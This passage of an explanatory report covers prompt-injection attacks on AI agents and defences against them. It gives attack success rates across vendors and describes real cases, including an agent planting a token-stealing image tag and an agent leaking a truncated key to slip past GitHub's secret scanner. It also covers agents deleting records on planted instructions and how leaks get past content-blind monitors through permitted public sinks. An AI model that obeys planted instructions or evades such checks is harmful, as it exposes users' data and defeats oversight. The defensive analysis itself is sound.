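### OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI has built its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained GPT-5.6 against it. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, watches the response and revises its approach until it reaches a goal such as uploading private data.

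In August, direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The direct figure may understate how often such attacks succeed, because OpenAI had trained the model to resist GPT-Red.

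OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About 2.9% of indirect attacks, the kind that matter to someone like Ana, therefore succeeded. If OpenAI used comparable tests, this is a modest improvement in two months.

The fixed list in the first row of the table gives the best comparison for Google. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is no longer Google's newest model, did better than any other company's model except Anthropic's, but still failed within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. Most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan ran the test, and Anthropic published the comparison. It leaves out models that had been targets in recent contests, because participants tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking.

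OpenAI's 2.9% and Anthropic's 1.0% aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figure is a rate per attempt on its own tests, while Anthropic's is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on Gray Swan's tests. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents from earlier in 2026 and found that the companies differed even in which tests they used.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

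### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

An attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing. At Opus 4.5's contest rate of 0.5%, the formula gives the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts as 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.9%, the chance would be about 95%.

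Real attempts are rarely independent, however, and the formula can be wrong in either direction.

The formula treats attempts as independent, so it overestimates an attacker's success over repeated attempts when some situations are much harder to attack than others. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts a 79% chance of success within eight attempts, but in the actual test the rate took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Once an attacker has failed many times in the same situation, it is probably one of the hard ones, and the next attempt will probably fail too. The coding results for Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. At 9.3% per attempt, 200 independent attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have broken them all, but nine were never broken.

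The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Most attempts in the contest were part of a search for wording that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has already found a working text is therefore far more likely to succeed than the 0.5% rate suggests.

Attacks on different victims are also not independent. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If the agents reading that email run the same model with similar instructions, they are likely to respond similarly, so the attack may succeed against very few of them or a large share.

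### Attacks outside the laboratory

The attacks on GitHub, Claude Desktop, WhatsApp and Azure DevOps users were all demonstrations by researchers. There is less evidence about what criminals do, and it is easy to overstate because an agent may not obey the planted instructions, or may obey them without harming anyone.

In June 2026, Microsoft described prompt injection attempts it had seen in public code repositories where an agent automatically reads new issues or pull requests. These workflows used products from several vendors. In one case, someone had hidden instructions in an HTML comment, as Rosales did in his attack on Azure DevOps.

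In another case, the agent obeyed. It worked on a copy of a large documentation project, where it could search and read files and open pull requests without human oversight. A stranger filed an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature and listed each step for the agent to take. The agent found the right page and added an invisible image tag. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the tag would have run code in visitors' browsers and stolen the tokens that kept them logged in.

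Microsoft believes the person was testing attacks on the copy to find out which ones worked before using or disclosing them. A stranger's text steered a working agent outside a laboratory, but Microsoft reported no harm to any visitor.

The same article describes a more serious flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs an agent in a repository's automated workflows. Microsoft's own researchers found the flaw and tested it in a laboratory. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands, but not the one that reads files. Planted instructions led the agent to use the file tool to read a secret Anthropic key from the machine it was running on. They also made the agent leave off the key's first seven characters, so GitHub's secret scanner did not recognize it. An attacker could put the missing characters back. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on May 5, six days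 after Microsoft reported the flaw.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This average does not show how many companies had such breaches, or how much of the damage came from the injection rather than weak security elsewhere.

The shortage of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Attackers may have found easier ways to make money. Victims may also have failed to notice attacks, since contest participants produced more than 8,600 successful ones, most of which had to stay hidden from the user.

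### Better training or limits on the damage

Some people expect training to make models resistant enough for ordinary use, and they have good reasons. On the updated Gray Swan list, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Developers can also use an automated attacker like GPT-Red to find new attacks before criminals do, then train the next model on them. Results from the contest also suggest that resistance depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

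Training a model to resist planted instructions also restricts users little. The model can still combine tools, which an agent could not do under Maloyan and Namiot's ban on passing data between servers. A model can be useful without resisting every attack, just as companies let employees read email even though some of them fall for phishing.

The opposing view is that developers should assume a model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do when that happens. The Decoder reported that OpenAI, which has invested heavily in training, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's March 2026 guidance recommends designing systems so that a successful attack does limited damage. David C gave developers similar advice in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Dziemian and colleagues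 also call for such limits, because the same attacks worked on models from several companies.

Opus 5's jump from 2.7% to 90.9% is the best argument for limiting what an agent can access, because a success rate covers only attacks already tried. A token that can't open a private repository will keep an agent out of it even if the next attacker is far better than Shade.

Detectors do not provide this kind of limit, because they judge text, as the model does, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both. The Decoder reported a 0% success rate for browser attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own products. In Anthropic's September test, the rate was also 0% with the detectors on but 2.1% with them off, so training alone did not stop every attack. In coding, detectors reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, but the attacker still succeeded at least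 once in all 40 scenarios.

On this evidence, developers can rely on a model's training when mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. One failure in a thousand may be acceptable for an agent that sorts bug reports, where the worst result is a wrong label. That rate is too high for an agent that can release a payment company's software, because a single successful attack could affect every customer.

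## Whether anyone is asked before a destructive tool call

Even if a model sometimes follows instructions from an untrusted source, a person can still stop a harmful call if the software asks them first. MCP recommends this confirmation but doesn't require it, and it splits the responsibility between the host and the tool server, which usually have different developers. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues read the source code of both hosts and servers to find out how often either asks for confirmation.

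They count a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. Ana's tool for sending mail and Desktop Commander both qualify.

### Two places to ask

The host can ask the user before it forwards a call, as Cursor did in the WhatsApp attack. The tool server can also send a question for the host to show the user, as in Supabase's example of a query that would delete data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this elicitation. Under its *Elicitation* (2026), the user can accept, decline or close the question without answering. A host that supports elicitation must declare this with every request, and a server may not send questions to a host that doesn't.

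The specification does not tell a server what to do when the host can't relay its question. Yao and colleagues found a database server in the official MCP registry that asks before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the host doesn't support elicitation. By default, the chat application LibreChat and the coding tool Cline don't relay such questions or show prompts of their own, so a user of either would lose the database without warning. Some developers assume the other side will ask. According to its instructions, a server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

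A server can also attach labels called annotations, which mark a tool as read-only or destructive. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explained that hosts should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool. But many servers don't label their tools, and hosts differ in how strictly they follow this default. A dishonest server can also label a deletion tool as read-only.

### What servers do

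Yao and colleagues sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what happens when an agent calls them under the server's default settings.

| Tier | Confirmation by the server | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | None, and no destructive label | A tool deletes a file as soon as the agent calls it |
| T1 | A destructive label only | A tool for deleting contacts has the label, but the server never asks |
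| T2 | A check that the model can pass by itself | A tool refuses until the agent repeats the call with a "confirm" flag switched on |
| T3 | A question to the user if the host can relay it; otherwise the tool runs | The database tool described above |
| T4 | A question to the user; without an answer the tool refuses | A tool returns an error saying that it needs a host with elicitation and has done nothing |

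The official registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories. The researchers kept 17,554 public projects in three common programming languages, then selected the 200 with the most stars and a random 800 of the rest. A program found 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for example because the name contained "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies read the code of 366 flagged tools and assigned each a tier, and a third settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the 366 to be destructive.

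Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and they agreed with the models on the tier of 58 tools. They disagreed with the models more often about which tools were destructive, because the models had counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

The flagging program was the weakest part of the method. It missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool. After adding the missed tools to their estimate, they concluded that 90% of destructive tools are at T0 or T1 (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%), 9% are at T2, and fewer than 1% are at T3 or T4.

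Elicitation was rare even where developers could have used it. Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mentioned it, and 168 tools across 19 of them asked the user by default before a destructive action. When the host couldn't relay the question, 38 of these tools refused to run, 30 ran anyway, and 100 accepted a flag that the model could set.

### What hosts do

The researchers examined 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were toolkits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host did with an ordinary tool call in a new installation. A second agent, from another company, repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

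Of the 41 hosts, seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompted the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI used the tool's labels to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code used a language model. The other 32, including 16 of the applications and every toolkit, had no approval step. A destructive label made no difference in 39 hosts, because they either prompted anyway or ignored it.

A programmer who follows the shortest example in a toolkit's documentation gets an agent that makes destructive tool calls without asking anyone, although 12 of the 16 toolkits offer an approval option or a place to add one. Toolkit makers can reasonably argue that the programmer who builds the application should decide when it asks for approval.

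Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with applications, the tool would run without an approval step. The host would prompt the user in 31.9%, and the server would reach the user in 2.9%. When toolkits were included, the share of pairs in which the tool would run without approval rose to 74.9%.

These are shares of possible combinations, and each application counts equally, however many users it has. The 60.7% is mostly due to the 16 of 25 applications that don't ask. When the researchers added seven closed-source products, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, it fell to 47.5%. A drop that large implies that almost every pair involving those seven had some kind of check, although the researchers relied on the companies' documentation for this.

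### An instruction planted in a list of notes

Yao and colleagues tested what happens when no one is asked before a deletion. They built a small server that could list and delete notes, and connected it to four of the toolkits. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one old draft. The returned list contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records as well. In different runs, the instruction took the form of a message from the account's owner, a housekeeping rule, an error message or a standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark.

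The researchers ran each of five low-cost models 240 times. GPT-4o-mini deleted the tax records in 215 runs, Qwen3.7-Flash in 153, Mistral Small in 101 and Gemma 4 in 10. Together, these four models deleted the records in 479 of 960 runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried to delete them. The models varied too much for the total to predict how another model would behave. The models that did best in Gray Swan's contest would probably have obeyed far less often.

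In a third of the experiment's runs, the server only labelled its deletion tool as destructive. The four models tried to delete the tax records 180 times and succeeded every time. In the other runs, the server refused to delete anything until the model set a confirmation flag. When the planted text didn't mention the flag, 127 of 169 attempts still succeeded, because the tool's specification and the server's refusal both named the flag and the model set it. When the planted text named the flag, 172 of 175 attempts succeeded.

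A flag like this may catch a careless mistake, but it doesn't show that the user consented, because it is set by the model that the attacker has already misled. DeepSeek's model resisted the attack, but when deleting the note that the user had asked it to delete, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without checking with the user.

### What better defaults would change

Yao and colleagues calculated what three changes would do in the 25 applications, and the table gives their results. The last column covers tools that the program flagged but that turned out to be harmless.

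| Default | Destructive tool runs without approval | Destructive tool refuses because the host can't relay its question | User sees a request about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

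Relaying questions would achieve little because so few servers send any. Making every tool refuse would be safe, but most of the tools would stop working. Some would refuse even after the user had agreed to the host's prompt, since a server can't detect that prompt. The researchers suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain a person's approval, so that a server would refuse only when nobody had been asked.

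Prompting for every tool without a safe label would close most of the gap. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools wrongly labeled safe. But users would see prompts for 82.6% of the harmless pairs, up from 32.5%. That figure understates the burden, because the column includes only tools that the program flagged as dangerous. An unlabeled search tool, for example, would also trigger a prompt.

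### People who approve without reading

More permission prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That could simply mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

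This decline is habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal the more often it appears. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might read more carefully. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each call. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. Safety in those products now depends more on the classifier than on whether anyone reads a prompt.

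In a study outside the laboratory, *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of these pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they left on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months. The agents may have been writing better code by the end, which would justify more approvals, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

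Many users avoid the prompts by choosing "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this the most common way for products to reduce fatigue and the worst for long-term security, because each click permanently adds to what the agent may do without asking. Among Claude Code users, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

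*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which may also be among the 80, the user had seen a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

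Some products try to learn from users' past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadline pressure. A product that treats it as a preference could approve actions the user never considered.

### "Options, Not Clicks"

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, May 2026) describes consent erosion, in which an agent's effective permissions gradually grow beyond what the user meant to allow. The paper proposes making "always allow" narrower. Its program, ConLeash, sits between the host and its tool servers.

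If an agent needs to search a sales folder for prices, an ordinary "always allow" would approve the search tool for every folder on the computer. ConLeash instead offers a few scopes, such as a single file or the sales folder. If the user picks the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home directory triggers a new one.

ConLeash describes each call, written *φ*, by four properties: where the data comes from (*l*ᵢ), where it goes (*l*ₒ), how sensitive it is (*τ*) and what the call does, such as reading or deleting (*E*). The possible values run from narrow to broad. One file is narrower than its folder, for instance, and the folder is narrower than the whole disk. An earlier grant *φ′* covers a new call only if the call is at least as narrow in every respect:

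*φ* ⊑ *φ′* if and only if *l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ*′*, *l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ*′*, *τ* ⊑ *τ′* and *E* ⊑ *E′*

The search of the home directory fails the first comparison. Deleting a file in the sales folder would fail the last one, because the user granted only reading. ConLeash asks the user if no grant covers a call or if equally specific rules conflict.

Users can also write prohibitions in plain English, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. These override every grant. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent copies or compresses it, so the rule still applies to a secret file inside an archive.

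A language model describes each call in terms of the four properties, and an ordinary program makes the decision. Planted text therefore can't make ConLeash ignore a rule, but if the model misdescribes a call, the program will apply the rule to the wrong facts.

On 984 test sequences based on 13 real servers, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the calls it should have allowed and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what was permitted. But the test mainly measures how consistently the program applies its rules, because a language model wrote the sequences and Li and colleagues derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The paper's figure of 8.2 milliseconds per decision excludes the language model that describes each call, which takes 4.69 seconds unless the program has stored the answer.

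The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Among the 1,435 tool calls, they identified 291 that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in Anthropic's test, but it missed nearly all of the 291 calls here because it checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. In one session, the user had approved work on one project, but the agent deleted a folder in another. Auto mode allowed this as a routine operation on local files.

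Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt. Thirteen had said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to make prompts stop. Participants chose a lasting grant in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, but each ConLeash grant had a limited scope. Fifteen preferred ConLeash. Li and colleagues did not report how often participants refused when the agent went beyond a grant, so it is unclear whether the new prompts led to better decisions. A researcher also watched each session by video call, which may have made participants more careful than usual.

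If the grant had covered only the Pac-Man repository, the user in the GitHub demonstration would have seen a permission prompt before the agent opened the private repositories. However, ConLeash does not try to defend against malicious tool servers, and it doesn't support some useful limits, such as permission for today only.

### Rules that still end in a prompt

A later experiment gives reason for doubt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through one day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about the trip, went beyond what the user had asked for, even though no attacker was involved.

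One group approved or refused every action, and blocked 59.6% of the seven actions overall. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked 39.6%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% for the first group.

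Yan's data can't explain this difference. The categories were also much broader than ConLeash's grants, and a user who wants the assistant to book a taxi can hardly choose "never" for spending money. Narrower choices might lead more people to settle a question in advance. But ConLeash also depends on someone reading a prompt whenever a call falls outside a grant. Participants in Yan's study reported feeling in control whichever method they used, so a sense of control is poor evidence that a permission system works.

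### What one prompt can show

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warns about servers that change after the user has approved them, as the one in the WhatsApp attack did. Its nine recommendations include sandboxing tools, filtering outgoing traffic and logging every call, but not having a person approve tool calls. These priorities make sense given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Approval prompts may still be worthwhile for rare and serious actions, where people have less chance to get used to them, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

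Even someone who reads each request carefully sees only one call at a time, and the two requests used to steal Ana's contract would each have looked routine. As the Model Context Protocol project pointed out in its March post, whether an email search tool is safe depends on what other tools the agent has.

Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan, and people seem to consider plans more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of prompts to approve a single action. But an agent usually writes its plan before it reads the material it will work on. Ana would have approved a plan to go through her new mail when the assistant had not yet opened the stranger's message.

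## Limits on authority passed from one agent to another

Ana's assistant did all its work itself, but other systems split a task among several agents. An orchestrator deals with the user and hands parts of the job to sub-agents that specialize in tasks such as formatting or payments. This can be faster and cheaper, but each handover also passes on some of the user's authority, often without the user seeing it.

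### A summary that turned into a payment

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case.

1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox, a task that requires only reading.
2. The orchestrator reads a message in which a stranger has planted a request for a payment.
3. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent, but leaves out the restriction to reading.
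4. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through.

The payment service, like Azure DevOps in Rosales's attack, can check the credential but not where the request came from. The finance agent broke no rule it had received, because the restriction existed only in the orchestrator's context. Orchestrators often give sub-agents only a partial description of the task.

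AppOmni, which sells a monitoring tool for agents, found a similar weakness in Now Assist, an agent product from the business software company ServiceNow. Its agents could discover one another and were on the same team by default. Text planted by one user could lead a harmless agent to enlist a more powerful one. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agents ran with the privileges of whoever had started the task, unless an administrator had changed this. ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to describe the risk.

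Telling the finance agent to "only read" would help a little, but a model can ignore that too. A firmer rule is attenuation, which means an agent can never pass on more authority than it has. Enforcing this requires a separate grant for each agent, because a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out.

### What a grant contains

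Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a program that applies this rule. DelegateGuard sits between the agents and everything they can affect. A model may propose any action, but DelegateGuard decides whether it happens by looking it up in a table of grants, without consulting a model. A grant has seven parts:

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

- *h* is the holder, the one agent that may use the grant
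- *p* is the purpose, such as summarizing a contract
- *L* is the set of labels, meaning the kinds of data the holder may move
- *O* is the set of operations, such as reading or sending
- *S* is the set of sinks the holder may use
- *d* is the remaining depth, which limits how many more times agents can pass the authority on
- *r* records whether someone has revoked the grant

Before work begins, a trusted component called the adapter turns the user's request into the first grant, and all other grants derive from it. The design also relies on labels applied by the software that supplies the data. An email connector, for example, must mark private messages as private.

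When an agent proposes an action, DelegateGuard allows it only if all of these are true:

- the agent is the grant's holder
- the action's purpose falls within *p*
- its operation is in *O*
- all the labels on the data it moves are in *L*
- its sink is in *S*
- nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it

An agent can create a child grant *G*c from its own grant *G*p only if the child is at least as narrow in every respect:

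*p*c ⪯ *p*p, *L*c ⊆ *L*p, *O*c ⊆ *O*p, *S*c ⊆ *S*p and *d*c < *d*p

Here ⪯ means "falls within", and ⊆ means that every item in the child's set is also in the parent's. The depth must decrease at each handover, so every chain ends, and an agent with depth zero can't delegate.

Revoking a grant also revokes every grant that descends from it. This matters because sub-agents often take jobs from a queue, and one may start its job after the user has cancelled the task.

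In the invoice case, the first grant would have covered reading invoices and replying to the user. The orchestrator could not have given the finance agent permission to pay, because it never had that permission itself. But this limit works only if the payment tool accepts calls solely through DelegateGuard. A finance agent with its own bank login could pay without using DelegateGuard.

### A confidential contract, worked through

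Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarize a confidential contract, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to a second agent. Someone has planted an instruction in the contract to send certain clauses to an outside web address. Tran-Truong and colleagues give the two agents these grants:

| | Orchestrator | Formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | contract.summarize | contract.summarize/format |
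| Labels | {contract.confidential} | {contract.confidential} |
| Operations | {read, transform, transmit, delegate} | {transform, transmit} |
| Sinks | {user.response, internal} | {user.response} |

Purposes work like folder paths, so formatting falls within summarizing. If the orchestrator's depth is 1, the formatter's must be 0.

The formatter proposes to transmit the finished summary, labelled contract.confidential, to user.response. The agent and purpose match those in the grant, and the grant allows the "transmit" operation, the label and the sink. The user therefore gets the summary unless someone has cancelled the task.

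The formatter follows the planted instruction and proposes to send the same data to external.webhook, the outside address. DelegateGuard refuses because that sink is not in the permitted set, {user.response}, although everything else matches.

The planted text could instead mislead the orchestrator into trying to create a formatter with the sinks {user.response, external.webhook}. The requested set is not a subset of the orchestrator's own sinks, {user.response, internal}, so DelegateGuard refuses to create the child grant.

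The user receives the summary even though the contract contains an attack and a model has obeyed it.

### What happened in the tests

The researchers set up five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. They planted instructions in a tool's result, in the agents' shared memory or in a message from another agent. The attacker's goal was to send data outside, obtain a wider grant or act after the user had cancelled. Combining each workflow, location and goal gave 45 attacks. DelegateGuard blocked all of them and allowed the 45 ordinary actions paired with them. The paper treats this result only as a check that the code follows its own rules, since every attack involved something the grants excluded.

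In the next test, two small open models were given the planted text. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. The stronger models in Gray Swan's contest followed planted instructions far less often, so these rates say little about current products. But the test shows that DelegateGuard's protection works even when the model almost always follows the planted instructions.

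In a longer study of 90 runs, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages freely. DelegateGuard notified an agent when it refused an action, and the agent could then revise its plan once. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows (84.4%) without DelegateGuard and in nine (20%) with it. The agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks with DelegateGuard in place. In one email workflow, the model proposed the same transmission again after a refusal.

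All nine leaks came from code review, which leaked in each of its nine attacked runs. The other four workflows had no leaks in their 36 attacked runs. The overall leak rate of 0.20 therefore mostly reflects the choice of workflows, and a company that used agents only for code review could see no improvement.

The evaluation also compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences, including an allowlist, which is a fixed list of permitted sinks, and an output monitor, which blocks any message that contains the secret. The first two columns of results come from complete workflows run with scripted agents, and the last two from separate sets of five attempts.

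| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Ordinary tasks completed | Actions allowed after cancellation | Wrong data sent to a permitted sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Allowlist | 20% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The allowlist kept data away from unknown addresses just as effectively as DelegateGuard and is much easier to build. DelegateGuard is worth its extra complexity when users cancel tasks, or when one tool handles several kinds of data and an agent should have access to only some of them.

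### Why a permitted public sink still leaks

In the code review workflow, an agent reads about a security flaw that is still secret and posts a review comment on the repository, where outsiders can read it. Posting the comment is the agent's job, but the planted instruction makes the agent disclose the flaw in it.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and size of messages will let an agent send any secret through an authorized sink that outsiders can see. This result, their Proposition 1, covers any such monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operations, sinks and the chain of grants.

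The proof starts with a harmless comment that the monitor allows. Replacing the comment's text with the secret, while keeping the holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink the same, does not change the information the monitor receives. The monitor therefore allows the new comment too, and an outsider reads the secret.

The argument depends on the labels staying the same. In this workflow they do, because the grant lets the agent use data about the flaw in its comment. The prototype also accepts the agent's own statement of which labels a message carries, so a hijacked agent can leave one out. A stricter grant could keep anything about the flaw out of public comments, but enforcing it would require examining the content of text the model had rewritten to determine whether it still revealed anything about the flaw.

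The same pattern appeared in three more workflows with visible sinks, where 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. No attacks leaked data when the researchers treated every legitimate sink as private.

The output monitor does examine content, but it also stopped most ordinary work, because a user who asks for a summary of a confidential contract is supposed to receive confidential text. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend combining grants with content checks at the sinks outsiders can see, though they have not yet tested the combination.

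Limits on quantity would help less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes numerical ceilings, including on cost and on the number of irreversible effects, that can only fall as authority passes from one agent to the next. These could stop an agent from publishing a whole database, but they may not stop it from revealing a security flaw, because the details may fit in a single sentence.

Ceilings are more useful for things like spending, provided the agents share them. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) note that two agents with permission to make one purchase each will make two between them. Neither agent's grant is wider than its parent's, but the two grants combined are. To prevent this, software has to reserve each purchase against a shared total before the purchase goes through.

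### Who writes the first grant

DelegateGuard enforces whatever initial grant the adapter produces, even a bad one. When the researchers added a single outside web address to that grant as a supposed convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed because they relied on revoked grants. Other mistakes made the system unusable rather than unsafe. For example, leaving out permission to transmit blocked all ordinary actions.

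The prototype used prepared templates for its five workflows, which avoided the hardest part of what the adapter must do, interpreting ambiguous requests. For example, a real user might type "deal with these invoices" without saying whether to pay them.

Models are not yet good at judging which permissions a task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, had two models translate office tasks into permissions. One granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and omitted a necessary one in 21%. For the other, the figures were 42% and 11%. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, asked models to set file permissions for 120 command-line tasks, and the models often made both mistakes. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Splitting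 the work into two steps reduced successful attacks on every model tested. The model first simulated the task to list the files it would need, then examined each permission on the list.

People also make mistakes when they write the rules. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested a similar system with policies they had written in advance for each setting. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The system also refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it elsewhere. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used gaps in the policy, such as an unchecked input. The stricter rules also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

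An AgentCap policy can require a payment's recipient to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. In a version of the invoice case where the user does want the agent to pay bills, such a policy would make AgentCap refuse a payment to someone named only in a stranger's email.

Some systems sign their grants cryptographically. A signature can prevent forgery as long as the signing key stays secret, but it can't correct a bad rule. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) replaced the reviewing agent in a chain of four with a program that forged approvals and held the signing key. Every unsafe action went ahead without protection, but none did when the system used both signed approvals and a separate policy that checked each action. When each protection was tested alone, the policy still blocked every unsafe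 action, but signing blocked none because the program could sign its own forgeries. The researchers did not test an attacker without the key, against whom signatures should help more. They also wrote both the tasks and the policy, so the test did not show how well the policy would handle tasks they hadn't foreseen.

The adapter is the weak point, but a first grant that is too broad is rarely worse than the usual practice of giving the agent all of its user's authority. The adapter can also make that grant before any agent reads a stranger's text, so an attacker who can only send email cannot influence it. This protection is lost when the task itself comes from outside, as it did when a stranger's issue started one of GitHub's Agentic Workflows.

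For cases the rules don't cover, Tran-Truong and colleagues propose requiring confirmation from the user or a company policy for any new outside sink. A user might still approve a bad one, but would be asked before the work began rather than during it, among dozens of other prompts.

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

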